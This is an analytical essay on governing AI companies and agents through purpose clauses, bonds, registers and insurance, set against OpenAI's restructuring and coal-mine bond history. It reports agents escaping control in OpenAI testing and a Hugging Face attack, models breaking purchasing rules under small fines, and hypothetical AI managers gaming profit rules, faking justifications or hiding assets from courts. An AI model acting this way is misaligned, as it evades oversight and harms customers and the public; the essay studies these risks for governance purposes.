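The oldest kind of purpose limit is the objects clause, a passage in a company's constitution that lists the businesses it may pursue. English courts once enforced these clauses strictly. In *Ashbury Railway Carriage and Iron Company v Riche* (1875), a company formed to make railway carriages had agreed to finance a railway in Belgium. The House of Lords held that the contract was void and that even a unanimous shareholder vote could not have made it valid. This made the clause nearly self-enforcing, but the contractor lost his deal because of another company's constitution.

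Companies responded by listing every business they could think of, and Parliament later protected outsiders who dealt with them. Under Britain's Companies Act 2006, a contract outside the company's stated objects normally still binds the company. A shareholder can ask a court to stop the deal in advance, or the company can sue its directors for the loss, so enforcing the clause now depends on an attentive shareholder. Shareholders with three-quarters of the votes can usually change the clause, and shareholders can always change it if they all agree, so a sole owner can remove it alone.

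A charity has no owners who could release it from its purpose or sue to enforce it. The people it is meant to help are often too numerous or scattered to sue, so the attorney general acts for them. OpenAI's beneficiaries are "all of humanity", according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025).

A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company whose charter names a public benefit. In Delaware, its directors must balance that benefit against the shareholders' financial interests and the interests of other people the company affects. They have wide discretion in how they do so. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue over this balance. If the company is listed on a stock exchange, shares worth $2 million are enough.

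| | Who may change the purpose | Who may sue over a breach | What a court can order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity | Usually the board, but assets given for the old purpose generally stay tied to it | The attorney general; often a director; a donor only in some cases | Stop a transaction, remove directors, return assets to the charity |
| Public benefit corporation (Delaware) | The board and a majority of the shares | Shareholders above the threshold | Mostly stop or require an action; directors rarely pay damages |
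| Company with an objects clause (Britain) | Three-quarters of the votes, unless the constitution asks for more | A shareholder beforehand; the company afterwards | Stop a planned deal; make directors repay losses |

### The 2025 restructuring

OpenAI's first plan would have ended the charity's oversight of the business. Delaware's Attorney General, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024 and hired her own lawyers and a financial adviser, Moelis & Company. After she and California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, intervened, OpenAI announced that the charity would stay in control of a new public benefit corporation (PBC). Jennings issued a statement of no objection on 28 October 2025.

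The charity, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the PBC, while Microsoft held 27%, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. The Foundation controls the PBC through a special class of shares that lets it alone appoint the directors, under terms set out in the *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) that the California Department of Justice signed with OpenAI. The PBC has the same mission as the Foundation and can't change it without the Foundation's written approval. Before approving a change, the Foundation must give the Attorney General 21 days' notice, and he can hire experts at the Foundation's expense to review the change. He can't veto it, but the notice gives him time to go to court.

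OpenAI's purpose is therefore much better protected than an ordinary PBC's, but the agreement still has gaps. It names the San Francisco Superior Court as the place to settle disputes but sets no penalty for a breach. The Foundation may also give up its special shares, and most of its control with them. Bonta's office states that it is "expressly and solely relying" on information and representations from OpenAI. Jennings had her own financial adviser to analyse the transaction, which provided outside evidence about the finances, but a financial adviser is less able to provide evidence about the safety of the models.

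Ordinary shareholders will find it easier to sue if OpenAI goes public. The Next Web reported in May 2026 that the company was preparing for a listing at a valuation approaching $1 trillion. At that valuation, the 2% stake needed to sue an unlisted OpenAI would be worth nearly $20 billion, and few investors hold that much. After a listing, a shareholder would need only $2 million in shares. But shareholders who invested for profit may not want to sue to make the company give more weight to humanity's interests.

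### Who decides on safety at OpenAI

The Foundation's Safety and Security Committee has final authority over safety decisions. It can halt a model's release even if the measured risk is below OpenAI's own thresholds. A contract between the Foundation and the PBC must also give the committee an effective right of approval over the PBC's actions on safety and security. On these matters, the PBC's directors may consider only the mission, not the shareholders' financial interests. This rule is stricter than the usual balancing of interests, and it gives a director who wants to delay a profitable model a legal reason to do so.

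The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, cannot sit on the PBC's board, but he can attend its meetings and receives the information its directors get. According to *OpenAI Report Card*, a website by critics of the company, only two of the Foundation's 11 directors, Kolter and the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano, do not also sit on the PBC's board. Christiano's appointment in September 2026 came about six weeks before the agreement's deadline.

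Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen called the Foundation's control "illusory" in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), arguing that the nonprofit had never been seen to impose its values on the business. That is slightly unfair, because the nonprofit's board did dismiss chief executive Sam Altman in November 2023. But he returned within five days, after most of the staff threatened to leave, and most of the directors who had dismissed him were gone. The board had the legal power to remove him but couldn't run the company without the people who wanted him back.

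The committee also depends on what the company tells it. The memorandum doesn't require it to have testers or auditors of its own.

### Enforcement in 2026

Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI, gave it $38 million in its early years and now runs a competing AI company. He sued Altman and OpenAI for breach of charitable trust, arguing that they had abandoned the founding mission for profit. He wanted the court to remove Altman and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, undo the restructuring and return the gains to the charity, according to Coinlive.

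After a three-week trial and less than two hours of deliberation, the jury found on 18 May 2026 that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. It therefore never decided whether OpenAI had abandoned its nonprofit mission, according to the Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Fortune (2026) reports that the jury was only advisory, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict, and Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. So nobody yet knows what a court would count as a breach of OpenAI's mission. A donor can also lose the chance to find out by noticing a slow change too late or by waiting too long to sue after noticing it.

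In a petition that the San Francisco Foundation published, nonprofit groups urged the Attorney General to investigate OpenAI for abandoning its charitable purpose. A coalition that includes the Economic Security Project's California branch later asked him to have an independent party value the charity's assets and to examine whether the OpenAI Foundation's board was independent enough. These groups can supply arguments and publicity, but the Attorney General decides whether to act.

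The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face tested the safety arrangements more directly. Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC on 16 November. In the California Department of Justice's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, he alleges that OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment and missed signs that agents had already escaped. He also writes that OpenAI, by its own account, learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. If so, the Safety and Security Committee could hardly have stopped the attack, because it relies on information from the company, which had not noticed it.

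The lawsuit makes two claims, one under California's unfair competition law and one for public nuisance. Bonta did not allege breach of charitable trust, although he supervises charities that operate in California and has named the Foundation as a defendant. One likely reason is that a state can prove unsafe testing or misleading statements more easily than a betrayal of "all of humanity". Bonta could have brought the same two claims against an AI company with no charitable mission.

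The state is seeking court orders to change OpenAI's practices, the surrender of profits from the alleged misconduct, and penalties of $2,500 per violation from each defendant, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI has told Bonta's office of more than 80 cases in which it lost control of agents during testing. If a court counted each case as one violation by each of the two defendants, the penalties would total about $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. A court could count violations differently and impose a much larger penalty, but the orders and the surrender of profits are the more serious threat.

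OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the lawsuit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI has published and said the company has worked constructively with the Attorney General (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). No court has ruled on the allegations.

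Jennings served OpenAI with an investigative subpoena a year after approving the restructuring, according to Baker's *Delaware DOJ launches probe of OpenAI following Hugging Face hack* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general asked a court to stop OpenAI from working on its most advanced models without third-party oversight.

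The purpose limit had its clearest effect in 2025, when OpenAI wanted the attorneys general not to block its restructuring. They could delay it until the company accepted their terms, much as a licensing office can hold up an application. A year later, Bonta had to find out what had gone wrong and pursue it. The memorandum entitles his office to quarterly meetings with senior staff and timely information, but he alleges that OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public material, blog posts and redacted messages.

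An attorney general may also have reasons to go easy on a large local employer. OpenAI's first promise in the memorandum is to keep its headquarters in California. Investment in AI, about half of it linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, has helped turn the state's budget deficit into a surplus, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta sued despite this conflict of interest, but another attorney general might decide differently.

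### A purpose-bound company with a human-controlled parent

Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a structure for companies run by an AI system. An operating company signs contracts, owns assets and sells services, and the AI makes its daily decisions. A parent company owns the operating company and acts as its director, and a human with a duty of loyalty controls the parent. Brensing suggests Cyprus or Malta because both allow one company to be the director of another. He is developing a pilot in Cyprus.

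The AI is not a legal person, so nobody can sue it for exceeding its purpose. The purpose limits instead bind the operating company through its articles of association. The company may not violate human rights, take part in weapons development or act against the United Nations' development goals. Half its net profit goes to research, legal work and political advocacy on AI governance, including possible legal recognition of AI systems. It keeps the other half to expand its capabilities and stay in business.

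The parent can see much of what the operating company does. The company must log each significant decision with its input, reasoning and resulting action, and use cryptography to protect the log from tampering. It also records every payment and contract. Software monitors for activity outside the purpose, an independent auditor checks compliance once a year, and the public gets a report every quarter.

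The parent can veto decisions and shut the operating company down. Events such as crimes, prohibited activities, serious security breaches and unjustified "systematic deviation" from the purpose should lead to immediate suspension. Problems such as repeated complaints or a persistent lack of revenue lead to an investigation first. After a suspension the parent takes direct control, and if it dissolves the company, the remaining assets go to the stated purpose.

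This design is more detailed than Delaware's, and the protected log fills a gap in the Delaware draft. But Brensing doesn't specify which decisions must wait for the parent's approval. If the AI can sign a contract in seconds and a person reads the log days later, the veto comes too late to stop it. EU company law would usually hold the company to the contract even if it fell outside the stated purpose. The suspensions that Brensing calls automatic also require someone to decide whether a deviation was systematic and unjustified.

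The human in charge of the parent may not want to make that decision, especially if the forbidden business is profitable. Brensing also wants arbitrary shutdowns to hurt the parent's reputation and possibly expose it to legal action, because he hopes people and AI systems will cooperate without either side dominating. A person who is unsure whether a shutdown would count as arbitrary may therefore hesitate when speed matters most.

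Another objection is that owners could use such companies to escape responsibility. *From Slaves to Synths* (2026) similarly warns that legal personhood for AI could let people "hide behind synthetic fronts". Brensing replies that the parent keeps ultimate liability and that courts can look past a company set up to evade the law. But courts rarely do this, and the parent is itself a company. He requires no insurance and sets no minimum capital for either company, so both could lack the assets to pay damages.

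### Vague purposes and checkable ones

A purpose limit can constrain a company without enforcement when managers want to obey it, and at OpenAI it lets directors put safety before profit. An AI agent may also follow a purpose that its owner has put in its instructions. But if a manager ignores or misreads the purpose, both at OpenAI and in Brensing's design, the limit constrains the company only if an owner, court, regulator or insurer acts. The vaguer the purpose is, the harder it is for any of these parties to show a breach.

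OpenAI's mission has been compatible with very different decisions, though OpenAI may have made each of them sincerely. In a letter to Bonta, OpenAI (2025) said that its founders chose a charity because they thought that structure would best serve the mission, and that later changes of structure also served the mission as OpenAI faced competition from for-profit companies. According to the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI has also suggested that releasing AI widely makes it safer, yet its safety committee can halt a release on safety grounds.

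An AI manager could exploit such vagueness more easily than a human one, because it can write a plausible justification for every decision in the log. Brensing's suspension rule applies only to deviations "without justification", so an AI that does this might never trigger it.

Numerical rules help only if the agent can't manipulate the numbers. Suppose Brensing's operating company earns $200,000 before buying computing power and must give half its net profit to research and advocacy. If it buys no computing power, $100,000 goes to that purpose. If the agent first spends $180,000 on computing power for itself, net profit falls to $20,000 and only $10,000 goes to the purpose, even though the agent has followed the rule exactly.

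A narrow purpose is easier to check. A charter could allow an AI-run shop to sell books, buy only from listed suppliers, spend no more than $5,000 on an order and make no loans. A licensing office could then prove a breach with one bank statement, without arguing about what the agent intended. An insurer could estimate the largest likely loss and leave lending risks out of the premium. The shop's bank could even refuse any payment above $5,000, though enforcement would then depend on the bank.

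In *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, Fagan (2026) expects companies to spin off fully automated activities into separate entities with detailed instructions in their charters. One example is a newsletter that collects articles, emails them and takes payments. The manager of such an entity would be more like a trustee protecting property than a director making business judgements. Fagan explains that companies give managers discretion because a manager who must buy materials at a fixed price can't benefit when the market falls, and one who must take the lowest price may end up with an unreliable supplier. Narrow purposes therefore suit simple, predictable businesses better than a research laboratory.

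A company can also cause serious harm while staying within its purpose. The attack on Hugging Face began with a test, which a charter limiting OpenAI to AI research would have allowed because testing is an ordinary part of developing AI systems. To prevent the attack, the charter would have had to specify which networks the agents could reach and who had to watch them. A regulator could impose those safety rules on any AI company, whatever its purpose.

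## Bonds for AI agents, and the record of coal-mine bonds

Somebody has to go to court to enforce a purpose limit, and the company may have spent its money by the time the court rules. A bond takes the money out of the company's control before any harm occurs. Researchers have proposed several kinds of bond for AI agents, but these are too new to have a record of claims and payouts. American coal-mine bonds have a long record, because federal law has required coal companies to post them for clean-up since 1977.

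### How large a bond has to be

Suppose an AI-run company can gain $40,000 by billing customers for work its agents never did, and there is a 20% chance that somebody catches it. If it has posted a bond, it expects to lose 20% of that bond by cheating. Cheating therefore stops paying only when the bond exceeds $200,000. (If the company must also hand back the $40,000 when somebody catches it, a bond above $160,000 is enough.)

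Better detection can replace a larger bond. If the chance of detection rises to 50%, a bond of anything above $80,000 is enough. This matters because bonds cost even honest companies money. A company that borrows at 8% pays $16,000 a year to keep $200,000 locked up. It could instead pay a surety, a firm that guarantees the sum for a fee, which at 2% would be $4,000 a year. Unlike an ordinary insurer, a surety that pays a claim can demand the money back from the company, so the company still stands to lose money as long as it has assets left when the surety tries to collect.

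A bond large enough to deter cheating may be too small to compensate customers fully. The false bills might cost customers $500,000, including the damage from work they wrongly believed was complete. A bond of slightly over $200,000 would make cheating unprofitable, but if the company cheated anyway, the bond would cover only about 40% of the loss. A $500,000 bond would cover all of it, but many honest small companies couldn't get one.

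### Werbach's register of agents

Nobody can collect on a bond without knowing which agent caused the harm and who is responsible for it. In *Agents, Inc*, Werbach (2026) therefore proposes a three-tier register of AI agents. The tiers include basic registration, which gives an agent a unique identifier, and standard registration, which gives it a defined legal status, with legal protections that encourage people to register voluntarily.

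Full registration requires a surety bond, posted through a smart contract, a blockchain program that holds money and releases it under set conditions. It also requires a Ricardian contract for settling disputes, which is an agreement that both people and software can read.

Werbach claims that the register would supply the information an insurance market needs, starting a cycle that would sustain itself without government mandates. Presumably insurers would use the data to set prices, customers would prefer insured agents, and more owners would register to get insurance.

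He supports the proposal with a history of company registers, securities identifiers and business numbers, all of which helped outsiders identify complicated market participants. This history is good evidence that a register makes enforcement easier, but weaker evidence that insurance will follow, because insurers also need to know how often agents cause harm and how much that harm costs. They learn this mostly from claims, not from a register of names, so some insurers have to sell policies before the data exist. The first insurers of AI agents are doing so on the basis of audits.

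Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Count AIs*, also want a register but argue that voluntary registration won't be enough. A pedestrian hit by an AI-operated vehicle had no chance to choose a registered one. Agents can present false credentials, and buyers of illegal goods would rather deal with anonymous sellers. Even honest businesses may skip checking an agent's registration to save time and avoid learning something inconvenient. *How to Count AIs* proposes eventually requiring agents to register before taking significant actions and requiring businesses to verify their registration.

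Their argument is more convincing than Werbach's on this point, because the companies most likely to cause harm have the least reason to volunteer for a bond. But a mandate would need a working system for identifying agents. *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance* (Hadfield, 2026) includes the registration of autonomous agents among the legal institutions that governments still need to create, and AI Frontiers says current efforts to build such systems are at an early stage.

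### Letting an insurer post the bond

Hu and Chen (2026), in *Insured Agents*, propose that an insurer put up the money, so that each agent doesn't have to. The process has four steps:

1. The agent buys a policy. The insurer locks a bond in a public registry under the agent's identity. The agent pays a premium and may leave a deposit with the insurer as a deductible.
2. The agent shows customers proof of its cover before it takes on work.
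3. A customer who suffers a loss files a claim with evidence and a small deposit. The insurer examines the agent's internal records and either pays or refuses.
4. If the insurer refuses, the customer can post a larger deposit, which the insurer must match, and an outside verifier decides. If the claim is valid, the customer receives compensation from the insurer's bond. Whichever side loses forfeits its deposit and pays the verifier's fee.

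The insurer's access to the records is the most useful part of the design. To get cover, an agent must show the insurer private logs it would never publish, and the insurer has good reason to read them because its own money is at risk. The insurer can also raise the premium if the agent's code, history or safeguards look bad. Hu and Chen suggest keeping the logs in a trusted execution environment, a sealed area of a processor that protects data from the rest of the machine, but they acknowledge that attackers have found ways to extract data from such environments.

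Hu and Chen then prove that honest behaviour is an equilibrium under three conditions, meaning that no party can do better by changing only its own behaviour:

- Twice the customer's loss plus the dispute deposit must exceed the verifier's fee, so that customers pursue valid claims.
- The insurer's bond must at least equal the customer's loss.
- The agent's own deposit plus the value of its future business must exceed what it gains from misconduct.

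The proof works backwards from the last step. A customer with a valid claim will take it to the verifier, so the insurer saves money by paying immediately. The agent expects to lose its deposit and future business if it cheats, so it behaves honestly. The verifier rarely has to act, because the threat of calling it is enough.

The first condition contains a small mistake because the proof counts the loss recovered by a claim twice. With a loss of $100, a deposit of $50 and a fee of $240, the condition holds, because $250 exceeds $240. Yet a customer paying the fee would spend $240 to gain $150. The mistake is harmless if the loser pays the whole fee, as required under the dispute rules, but in the proof the winner pays it.

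The third condition matters more. Hu and Chen assume that the customer notices every loss and that the verifier never makes a mistake, so misconduct always has consequences. Suppose an agent could gain $40,000 by cheating but, if caught, would lose a $10,000 deposit and future business worth $50,000. The $60,000 loss exceeds the gain, so the condition holds. But if the chance of detection is only 20%, the agent's expected loss is $12,000, and the deposit and future business would have to exceed $200,000 together to deter it.

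The insurer's bond doesn't count towards that total, because the agent doesn't lose it. A large bond from the insurer protects customers and makes the insurer more watchful, but it deters the agent only through higher premiums, closer monitoring or loss of cover.

### Promises that software can check

*Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) describes another design, meant to make misconduct easier to prove. A provider makes a specific promise about its agent and deposits money to back it. The provider of an email assistant, for example, might promise that the assistant will write only to people on an approved list. Software records what the agent does, and the provider publishes a digital fingerprint of the record on a blockchain. If a customer challenges the agent's conduct, the provider sends the record to a verifier, who checks that it matches the fingerprint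 and then whether the agent kept to the promise.

The fingerprint shows whether somebody changed the record, but not whether the recording software missed an email. The scheme also works best for narrow promises, much as a narrow purpose limit is easier to enforce than a vague one. A verifier can check an address against a list far more easily than it can decide whether an agent gave bad investment advice.

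*Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes a related standard modelled partly on building contractors' performance bonds. A third party holds customers' fees in escrow until the agent's work passes an evaluation. If the agent handles a customer's funds, the customer can also buy cover, and the provider posts collateral before receiving the money. *The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests that agents could forfeit computing time instead of cash, but leaves the details to future work. Computing time might matter more to an AI manager than money, but it would do little to help a victim with medical bills.

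### When many agents fail together

Hu and Chen's second condition requires the insurer to have enough money to cover one customer's loss. A real insurer would cover many agents and would want to hold much less than the total it had promised. Suppose it holds $1 million and covers 100 agents for $200,000 each. It has promised $20 million but can pay only five full claims.

That may be enough if the agents fail independently. If each has a 2% chance of causing a full claim in a given year, the insurer should expect two claims a year, costing $400,000. It would face more than five claims in only about one year in 65.

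But the agents may run on the same AI model or use the same payment tool. If one flaw causes 20 of them to fail in the same week, customers claim $4 million but the insurer has only $1 million, so 75% of the claims go unpaid. The insurer could avoid this by holding the full $20 million, but then pooling the risks would save no capital. It could also limit how many agents it covers on the same model, but it would need to know which model each agent uses. Hu and Chen list failures from shared models as an open problem.

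They also propose a hierarchy in which specialist insurers check different risks and a master insurer posts the final bond. One specialist might test whether outsiders can manipulate the agent, while another checks its spending limits. The master insurer would treat an agent with certificates from both as safer. This avoids repeating checks, but if the master insurer does none of its own, a specialist's mistake also leads it to underprice the risk.

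### Reputations that agents can abandon

The prospect of losing future business can deter the agent from misconduct only if misconduct would lead to that loss. Some developers want to make agents' track records public. ERC-8004, a standard proposed in August 2025 for the Ethereum blockchain, provides separate registries for agents' identities, feedback about them and independent checks of their work.

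An agent with a bad record may be able to return under a new identity. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models an agent that can either build its reputation through honest work or cheat once and start again with a worse reputation. A good reputation attracts customers, which gives the agent a reason to protect it. But customers also entrust a reputable agent with more money, so it can steal more.

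Suppose a good record earns an agent $5,000 a month more than a new identity would, and a new identity takes three months to catch up. Abandoning the old identity then costs the agent at most $15,000, so stealing $40,000 and starting over is profitable. If catching up took a year, and the agent earned none of the extra $5,000 a month until the year ended, starting over would cost $60,000 and the theft would lose money.

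A bond that the agent loses when it cheats makes it more expensive to start over under a new identity. Gatta and his co-authors find that this can strengthen the incentive to stay honest, but it also raises the cost of honest work and may change how much effort the agent puts into it. Werbach's identifiers could help by linking each new identity to the same person. Bonds complement them by limiting the damage from identities that a register fails to connect.

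### Does an AI manager respond to losing money?

Like Shavell's argument, these calculations assume that whoever runs the company responds to costs. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib argue that AI managers will, even if they have no feelings about money. They propose the "A-corp", a company owned by identifiable humans and run by AIs. It could hold property, sign contracts and be sued. An AI manager would hold a secret digital key to the company and could give other AIs limited permissions, such as authority to spend up to $100. The law would treat every action signed with these credentials as the company's own, so the company couldn't blame a rogue subordinate.

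According to this argument, an AI needs resources to pursue any goal, above all the computing power to run. The A-corp owns those resources. If a court orders it to pay damages, its managers have less left to pursue their goals, which gives them a reason to take precautions. They also have a reason to share control only with AIs that have similar goals. Companies whose managers trust the wrong AIs will run out of money and close, so over time the better-organised ones will survive.

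Arbel and colleagues answer three main objections. The first is that they treat software as human. They reply that an agent only has to change its behaviour when costs change. The second is that an AI might obey the law only until it was rich enough to stop. They respond that courts could see and confiscate an A-corp's assets, and that other A-corps would have an interest in stopping a rogue one. The third is that A-corps might come to own much of the economy. They answer that governments could tax A-corps and redistribute the money.

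The second reply is less convincing than the others, because an AI preparing to break the law could first move its assets beyond a court's reach. A bond held by someone else would be harder to move.

The argument also has a gap that a bond could help fill. An A-corp that has nearly run out of money is judgment-proof, and a reckless gamble may be its best chance of achieving its goal. Competition won't necessarily correct this, because it removes companies that run out of money whether or not they have harmed anyone, and it favours careful ones only if victims usually manage to sue and collect.

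Desai and Riedl (2026) prefer to start with software. They argue that computer scientists can address many concerns about agents through system design, and that these controls may be stronger than the law's methods for disciplining human agents. For example, a payment system that rejects transfers above $100 works whether or not the threat of losing a bond affects the agent's behavior. But somebody must know in advance which actions to block, whereas a bond can also cover harm that nobody foresaw.

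### What the experiments show

In *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026) tested twelve language models as purchasing assistants. A rule required them to use certified suppliers for purchases above $1,000. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 for toner cartridges, while an uncertified one offered better quality and faster delivery for $2,800. When the instructions stated the rule as a command and mentioned no fine, ten of the twelve models complied every time.

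The researchers then told the models that an audit was unlikely and the fine was $2,400. Compliance fell to 34% for Google's Gemini 3 Flash and 48% for its Gemma 4 31B. It fell for five other models, mostly by less, and stayed at 100% for the remaining five. Breaking the rule saved $2,400 and would probably go unpunished, so it made financial sense. This suggests some AI managers respond to money, but also that a small penalty can be worse than none, because they may treat it as the price of breaking the rule.

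A large penalty didn't reliably make the models comply. In another version, an audit was likely and the fine was $7,200, but the instructions said the rule wasn't mandatory. Gemini 3 Flash complied only 18% of the time, although breaking the rule would probably have cost more than it saved. Four models complied every time. The wording may have affected compliance more than the fine did, but this comparison can't separate their effects.

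*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports a more discouraging result from a game in which four players decide how much to put into a shared pot. Letting players punish each other raised human contributions in the final round by about twelve tokens, out of a possible 20, but slightly lowered AI contributions at every model size tested. The models included small ones, with 3 billion and 32 billion parameters, so stronger models might behave differently.

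Neither experiment tested a bond. In the purchasing test, the employer would have paid the fine, and the agent had no money of its own to lose. The results give insurers a reason to test how a particular model responds before relying on a deductible to keep it honest. An insurer with access to the models' stated reasoning could also have spotted most of the more than 6,000 violations in the purchasing study, because the models mentioned the rule in 96% of them.

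For now, a bond is likely to work better on the people around an AI manager than on the AI itself. An owner who could lose $200,000 has a reason to choose a reliable model and limit what it can spend, and a surety has a reason to check that the owner has done so.

### Permits and bonds for coal mines

Coal companies have human managers who can respond to financial incentives, and the harm from mining is easier to value than most harm from AI agents. An engineer can estimate the cost of refilling a mine, and an inspector can see whether the company has done it. So bonds should work better for coal mining than for AI-run companies.

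The Surface Mining Control and Reclamation Act of 1977 combines a licence with a bond by requiring a company to submit a clean-up plan and post a bond before it receives a permit. The bond must be at least $10,000 and large enough for the authority to finish the clean-up if the company doesn't. The company can recover up to 60% after refilling and regrading the land, and more once plants are growing. It gets the rest after a waiting period, normally five years, or ten in dry regions.

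The permit and the bond strengthen each other. The authority uses the plan to calculate the bond, and the company can't start mining until it posts the bond. Returning the money in stages also gives the company a reason to finish the work.

But the Act lets the authority accept a company's own promise to pay in place of money or a third party's guarantee. This is a self-bond. Under the federal rule, a company must have operated for at least five years and must normally meet one of three tests:

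- a credit rating of A or higher;
- a net worth of at least $10 million, with limits on its debts;
- fixed assets in the United States of at least $20 million, with the same limits on its debts.

A company's self-bonds can't exceed 25% of its tangible net worth in the country. A self-bond resembles Delaware's proposed capital floor more than a real bond, because the money stays with the company and the authority relies largely on the company's accounts.

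### The bankruptcies of 2015 and 2016

Three of the largest American coal companies went bankrupt within nine months as demand for coal fell. Alpha Natural Resources filed in August 2015, Arch Coal in January 2016 and Peabody Energy in April 2016. Together they had more than $2 billion in self-bonds.

In May 2015, Wyoming told Alpha that it no longer qualified for self-bonding and had 90 days to replace its self-bonds. Alpha filed for bankruptcy before the deadline. The rule had worked as written, but it required the company to find a guarantor just when guarantors had most reason to refuse. Wyoming could have tried to stop the mining, but that would have cut off the income Alpha needed for the clean-up.

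The state settled for a priority claim in each bankruptcy, which would put it ahead of most other creditors for a limited sum.

| Company | Self-bonds in Wyoming | Wyoming's priority claim | Share covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | About $411 million | $61 million | 15% |
| Arch | About $486 million | $75 million | 15% |

Peabody reached similar settlements with several states. The claims were a fallback in case the companies closed, so the 15% does not measure what the states lost. All three businesses reorganised, mining continued, and third-party guarantees or collateral replaced Wyoming's self-bonds. The state avoided a huge clean-up bill largely because the mines were still worth running. An AI-run company whose main assets are a rented model and a few contracts may have much less to reorganise.

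Arch's case also shows how a company can pass a financial test while its group is in trouble. It had qualified through a subsidiary, Arch Western Resources, whose accounts looked healthier than those of the heavily indebted parent. An owner of several AI-run companies could similarly move debts out of the company that a regulator examines.

In August 2016, the federal mining office urged states to stop accepting new self-bonds and began work on a stricter rule. It dropped both efforts the following year. In *Coal Mine Reclamation* (2018), the US Government Accountability Office reported that authorities held about $10.2 billion in clean-up guarantees in 2017, of which roughly $1.2 billion were self-bonds. It asked Congress to consider abolishing self-bonds, but Congress did not abolish them. The federal rule still allows them under the old tests, although states can refuse them or set stricter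 conditions. Wyoming adopted tighter requirements in 2019.

### West Virginia's dependence on a few guarantors

Replacing self-bonds with third-party guarantees solves one problem, but the guarantees can still be too small, or too many can come from the same firm. Both have happened in West Virginia. The state limits most bonds to $5,000 an acre, so a 200-acre mine needs a bond of at most $1 million even if the clean-up would cost $3 million. A state fund, financed mainly by a tax on coal production, pays the difference when a company abandons a mine. As coal production falls, the fund collects less, just as more companies are likely to fail.

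In 2020, ERP Environmental Fund ran out of money. It had taken over many mines from Patriot Coal, another of the companies that went bankrupt in 2015. ERP held more than 100 permits, and a single surety, Indemnity National, had guaranteed over $100 million of its bonds. State officials could have revoked the permits and collected the bonds, but they asked a court to appoint someone to manage the mines instead. They warned that taking over all the sites at once could bankrupt the state fund.

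West Virginia's legislative auditor reported in 2021 that Indemnity National had issued about two-thirds of the state's mine bonds. Each bond might have looked sound when an official approved the mine's permit, but if many mines failed together, the state would depend on one firm to pay for most of them. The example of the insurer with 100 agents has the same weakness. Officials can reduce it by limiting how much coverage they accept from any one guarantor, although companies may then struggle to find enough guarantors willing to cover them.

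The shortfall extends beyond West Virginia. Erin Savage of the environmental group Appalachian Voices estimated in *Repairing the Damage* (2021) that outstanding clean-up work in seven eastern states would cost between $7.5 billion and $9.8 billion. The available bonds totaled about $3.8 billion, roughly 40% to 50% of the cost. Companies will do some of this work themselves, so the public won't necessarily pay the whole difference.

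In 2022, West Virginia's legislature approved a $50 million loan to start a mutual insurer, owned by its policyholders, that could issue mine bonds. The new insurer would reduce the state's dependence on Indemnity National, but its policyholders would be coal companies, and a slump in coal could hurt them all at once.

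## Insurance for AI agents tied to a standard and an audit

Insurers that cover AI agents today have to set prices before they have many claims to learn from. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a startup in San Francisco, tries to make up for this shortage by testing agents against a standard it wrote, AIUC-1. It sells insurance to companies whose agents pass. Its founder Rune Kvist told Fortune (2025) that insurance "creates financial incentives to reduce the risk".

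In February 2026 AIUC announced an insurance policy for ElevenLabs, a maker of AI voice agents. TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026) reports that the policy covers data leaks and money lost through hallucinations, which are false statements that an AI system presents as fact. ElevenLabs isn't an AI-run company, but anyone who insures one will also have to find out how its agents behave.

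### Who tests, who audits and who pays

AIUC-1 has more than 50 requirements. To limit hallucinations, for example, it requires filters that check an agent's answers against source material, and the agent must also pass tests. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI systems, which doesn't mention hallucinations. AIUC revises its standard every quarter, while ISO 42001 will probably go about five years between revisions. The report discloses that its lead author, Cristian Trout, and two co-authors work for AIUC. It also acknowledges that AIUC-1 is more burdensome than ISO 42001 and "something of a moving target".

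| Step | Who does it |
|---|---|
| Write and update the standard | AIUC, with outside advisers |
| Approve the auditors | AIUC |
| Test the agent, then retest it every quarter | AIUC |
| Audit code, settings, logs and policies | An approved auditor that the customer chooses |
| Issue the certificate | AIUC |
| Price and sell the insurance | AIUC |
| Pay claims | Traditional insurers, at least in part |

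According to the audit firm Schellman, AIUC tests an agent against realistic attacks, and Schellman then examines the evidence and decides whether the agent meets the standard. Another auditor, Sensiba, says the tests use thousands of adversarial prompts. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls the quarterly tests "third-party evaluations". AIUC is independent of the company whose agent it tests, but it has an interest in selling that company a policy.

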